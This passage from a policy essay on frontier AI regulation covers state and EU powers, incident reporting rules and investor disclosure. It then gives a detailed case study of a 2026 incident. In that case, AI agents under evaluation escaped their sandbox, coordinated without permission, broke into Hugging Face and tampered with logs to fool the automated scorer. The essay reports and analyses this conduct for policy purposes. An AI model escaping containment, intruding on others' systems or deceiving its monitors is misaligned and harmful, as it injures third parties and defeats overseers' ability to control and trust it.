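A fine comes after the release, when a dangerous model may already have millions of users. None of the three state acts expressly lets officials block a release because a model is unsafe. Illinois forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, so the $50 billion developer could go a year without filing for $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

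The EU goes much further. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for not complying. The Commission does not need a court order first, but the developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change it.

In the United States, Congress is still considering whether anyone should have such a power. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and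 said it would rewrite it.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts that it would have been clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The word "imminent" could make the power in Anthropic's draft almost unusable. After 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that progress was between 1.3 and three times its old rate. Government lawyers would have less time and a less cooperative company, and they would have to prove that a catastrophe was close. A court would be right to demand strong evidence before shutting down a product that hospitals and banks rely on, but the developer would hold most of that evidence.

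A trigger based on testing would be easier to apply. The regulator could hold back a model if the developer had skipped a required test or had not dealt with a critical finding, and the developer could ask a court for a quick review. The judge would decide whether a test had taken place, which judges are good at, rather than predict a disaster. The plumber's bank already handles its own launches this way.

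Among other federal ideas, a House bill proposes an AI "kill switch", and senators have discussed a duty of care for developers. In early December, Amodei published five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). The Great American AI Act draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's text are also still proposals.

If Congress overrides state law before 2028, it could abolish Illinois's audit requirement before anyone has carried out an audit. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law that state officials have designated, but only if that law requires independent audits and is at least roughly as strict about reporting incidents. Congress could override the act without meeting these conditions, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

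Any power to stop a model would have technical limits. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, so any decision to stop such a model has to come before release. A ban on release also leaves the developer free to use the model internally. METR asked Anthropic when each model had become available to most employees, because a model may help with research for some time before the public hears of it, or may never be released. Illinois requires summaries of the developer's own assessments of internal use, normally every three months, but gives officials no power to end that use.

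### Cost, secrecy, speed and expertise

The largest developers can easily afford compulsory checking, although critics say it will be expensive. METR's work at Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's time. Even at $1 million per person per year, that is about $530,000, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in less than six minutes. A full audit would need more people, and would also take up the time of the developer's own staff. Cost is a better objection to extending the same audit to small companies, but the Illinois revenue threshold already excludes them.

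Secrecy is a more serious concern, because secrets can also leak from an outside checker. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Illinois addresses this risk by letting developers keep the documents on their own premises. That protects the documents fairly well, and it removes much of the excuse for withholding the results from regulators, who could read them there.

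The complaint about slower releases applies to a test required before release, but not to the annual Illinois audit, which delays nothing. The $48 million week in the example is a real cost, and part of it falls on customers who wait longer for a better product. A short deadline for the regulator would limit the delay. An annual audit, however, may come too late. If METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, the company now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so the auditor may be describing how it handled models it has already replaced.

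The last objection is that state officials don't understand frontier AI. The Illinois act gives much of the work to the state's emergency management agency, which probably employs few people who have trained a language model. Private auditors are one answer. The agency can also charge developers for the cost of administering the act, which could pay for some specialists. NYU Stern suggests that the agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit contains. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can employ people whose job is to break frontier models. But a regulator that leaves all the expertise to auditors won't be able to tell a careful audit from a superficial one, particularly when it has seen only the redacted copy.

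## Reporting failures: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Officials and other companies can learn of a failure much sooner from an incident report than from an annual audit. If forged invoices get past a bank's document reader and the bank reports it, the software firm can warn its other customers. The bank's own testers can add the forgeries to their next test. A regulator that hears from three banks in one month can guess that the fault is in the model they share.

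Reporting works only if somebody notices the failure and the law covers it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers during a safety test. OpenAI was slow to notice, and California's reporting law apparently did not apply.

### Who must report, and how quickly

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
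| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State officials | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | State officials | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |

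The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

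The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could therefore lead to a report in the EU but not in California. The plumber's refusal would probably not lead to a report in either place.

A short deadline lets officials act while the danger continues, but early reports are often wrong or incomplete, so a 72-hour rule works best if developers can correct them later. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report an incident longer after it happens than a careful developer can.

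Most of these reports are not public. Starting in 2027, California will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state office that receives these reports, which could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does.

### Employees and outside researchers

Employees often know about a failure before regulators do. California's AI law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the company punishes an employee for doing so, she can sue, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

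Engineers in other teams have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. The law helps less when a practice is dangerous but legal. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

People outside the company also find flaws, but a developer's terms of use may forbid the attacks they need to try. They risk losing their accounts or being sued under computer-crime or copyright law. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a safe harbour for this work. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers in advance.

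Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. The usual worry about a safe harbour is that attackers will pose as researchers. That risk would be smaller if protection depended on conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly, taking no more data than necessary, and giving the developer time to repair it.

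Many flaws also affect several developers at once. In 2025 Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending each report to everyone whose product the flaw might affect. Ordinary software already has something similar, a public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI does. They collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. A language model sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk.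 Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

For 1,901 of the incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event.

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

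The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7 per cent). Their filings covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies had warned in advance of 58 per cent of incidents involving systems they provided, and of 24 per cent of those involving systems they only deployed. This fits the general pattern in which deployers know less about the systems than providers do. Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

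These figures probably overstate how much the companies disclose, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes may count as disclosure. Omitting a warning isn't necessarily illegal, since a harm that is serious for the victim can be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, which is not registered with the US securities regulator but is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

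Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This is encouraging, but mine injuries are easier to count than AI incidents, which can go unrecorded because nobody realises that a model caused them. In July 2026, OpenAI took several days to realise that a model had caused the intrusion at Hugging Face.

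### The intrusion

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability when the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI connected it to the evaluation.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had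 seen in May.

The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face still did not know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. OpenAI linked them to the attack on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

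Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its AI agents' role in the attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that Hugging Face told OpenAI. OpenAI says it discovered the link through its own investigation and then notified Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and made it public.

The figures for the attack's length also differ, mostly because they measure different things. Hugging Face counts roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The roughly 17,600 actions it recovered from the agents' logs span about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, according to an extract from its timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The longer period presumably includes preparation before the agents got in.

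OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the models' behaviour. They identified about 1,200 agents that had been communicating without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were separate running copies of a few models. OpenAI says an internal research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, while early press reports mentioned three models.

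### What each party controlled, knew and owed

In the plumber's case, the developer, the deployer and the operator could each blame the others. In this intrusion, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. It built the models, chose the test, reduced the safeguards and ran the computers. No customer had given a careless instruction, and no contract transferred the risk to someone else.

Knowledge was still divided, but this time between teams in the same company. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and another was deciding in July whether to resume the tests. A single owner who received both reports and could stop the evaluation might have prevented the attack. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to the early signals.

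Hugging Face controlled its own servers, which had the flaws that the agents used. It owed its customers reasonable security and an honest account of what had happened. It gave that account quickly and advised users to replace their access tokens. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that five customer datasets were accessed. The customers could have done very little to prevent this.

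Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first asked commercial AI models to analyse it, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Vetting researchers' accounts in advance could help victims in the same position.

The supplier of some software in OpenAI's test environment had a smaller part. Its product contained flaws that nobody had reported, and its duty was to repair them once it knew. This part of the reporting system worked much as it should. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the supplier's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

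The harm came from a test meant to make AI safer. In its first statement about the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left out the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That aim is legitimate, since testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals. But leaving out the safeguards made the models much more dangerous to everyone else. OpenAI later measured the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation and found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce it more than a hundredfold.

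### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 had been in force for six months. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI still did not have to notify the state, because the act covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

The first three parts of the definition clearly don't fit. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the attack caused harm on the scale the act defines as catastrophic (dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage).

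The fourth part, on deception, is less clear. METR and Redwood found that agents tampered with records of their actions to fool the automated system that scored the test. The test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would answer that fooling a scorer is ordinary cheating. That argument is reasonable, but the act would be better if its application to this incident did not depend on it.

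KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but that no similar public disclosure rule applies to a developer whose model does the hacking.

A shorter reporting deadline alone would have achieved little, because OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly on 21 July, one day after discovering it. If the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, a 15-day deadline running from discovery would have ended on 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline on 23 July. The longer delay was the nine days between the break-in on 11 July and its discovery on 20 July.

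The EU's code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is uncertain whether the deadline applied, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack.

### Possible claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-crime law, also lets some victims sue. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have broken it. But the law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Courts have not settled whether a model's reasoning counts as the intention of the company that runs it. A prosecutor could point out that staff let the tests continue after the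 warnings, but that looks more like recklessness than intent, and even the offences that cover reckless damage require intentional access.

Negligence seems to be Hugging Face's best claim. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on this evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its lawyers could reply that engineers improved the current system using what they learned from the attack, so its performance doesn't show what July's version would have caught. They could also argue that some of the loss was purely financial, or that Hugging Face was partly at fault because of its own flaws. But California's AB 316 would stop them from arguing that the models caused the harm autonomously.

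Hugging Face may not want to sue. In OpenAI's first statement, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration.

Product liability fits badly because OpenAI had not sold the research model. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits better, since few organisations run experiments like this one. A court would have to decide whether the activity stays highly dangerous even when the developer takes reasonable care. OpenAI's claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents suggests that it might not.

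Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by the whole community, and a state can use it to get a danger removed. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. A California appeals court upheld its use against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. An attack on one company looks like a private wrong, so a state has to show that the developer's continuing conduct threatens the wider public.

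### The states respond

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. It said OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. OpenAI could face penalties in a later lawsuit if it destroyed the records after receiving the letter, even though the letter is not a court order.

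Alabama followed with a subpoena under its consumer-protection law, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served a subpoena at the end of September as part of an ongoing investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

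On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state alleges public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows the state to win penalties without proving that a particular customer lost money.

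The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27 cases, Xinhua reports. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two figures properly. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been brief and harmless, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. But Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In late July, the company had spoken of "a small number of cases" involving accounts on other services. It may have believed this at the time, as its review was still under way.

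The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). None of these allegations has been proved.

California is asking for a court order to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, repayment of money OpenAI improperly obtained, surrender of the resulting profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court instead counts each person who received a misleading statement as a violation, a million recipients would mean up to $2.5 billion per defendant. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore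 bring far larger penalties than the claim about the tests themselves, although judges have discretion to set much lower amounts.

OpenAI says that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and it points to its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. This may bear on whether OpenAI was less careful than its competitors, but it does not rebut the charge that the company told the public one thing about its testing and did another.

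A large penalty could also make other developers more reluctant to disclose their mistakes. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own, and the state can now use much of it in court. The state would reply that OpenAI did not disclose most of the 80 incidents. A clear duty to report them would have prevented this argument, because OpenAI would not have had to decide what to reveal.

### What a testing law needs

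A law that requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities will cause more tests like this one. Banning such tests would leave developers guessing which safeguards a model needs, so the law has to make the tests safe for outsiders, who have not agreed to take part. By contrast, a European bank knows about a test attack on its own systems, and the testers must carry insurance.

Containment is the first priority, so before a developer reduces a model's safeguards, a separate team should try to break out of the test environment. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the models found flaws that the company had not known about, so developers should design for the failure of at least one barrier. OpenAI has since built controls meant to prevent a single compromised component from giving a model internet access. A regulator could ask to see evidence of such controls, in confidence, before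 a test starts.

Monitoring has to cover the most dangerous tests, and someone must have the authority to stop them. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses what happened on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A law could adopt the same default, though the right time limit will change as models get faster.

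The developer should have to notify the owners of any systems its model enters, as well as the state. It should do so once it has good reason to suspect an intrusion, so that victims can start protecting themselves before the investigation is finished. It would need to keep logs of which systems its agents entered so that it knows whom to notify. An exemption for safety evaluations makes sense while a model stays inside the test environment, but it should end once the model reaches someone else's computer, because the owner needs to know which data to check and which passwords to change.
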